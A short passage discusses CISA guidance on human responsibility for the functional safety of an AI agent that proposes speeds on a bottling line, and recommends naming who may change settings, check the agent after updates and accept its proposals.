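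CISA holds that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but this principle doesn't identify which person is responsible. The operator who accepted a proposed speed may have had no say in the speed table, the choice of model or the number of proposals she had to review. CISA recommends defining the roles of everyone who develops, runs and maintains the AI, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. For the bottling line, that means naming who may change the speed table, who checks the agent after an update and who may accept its proposals.
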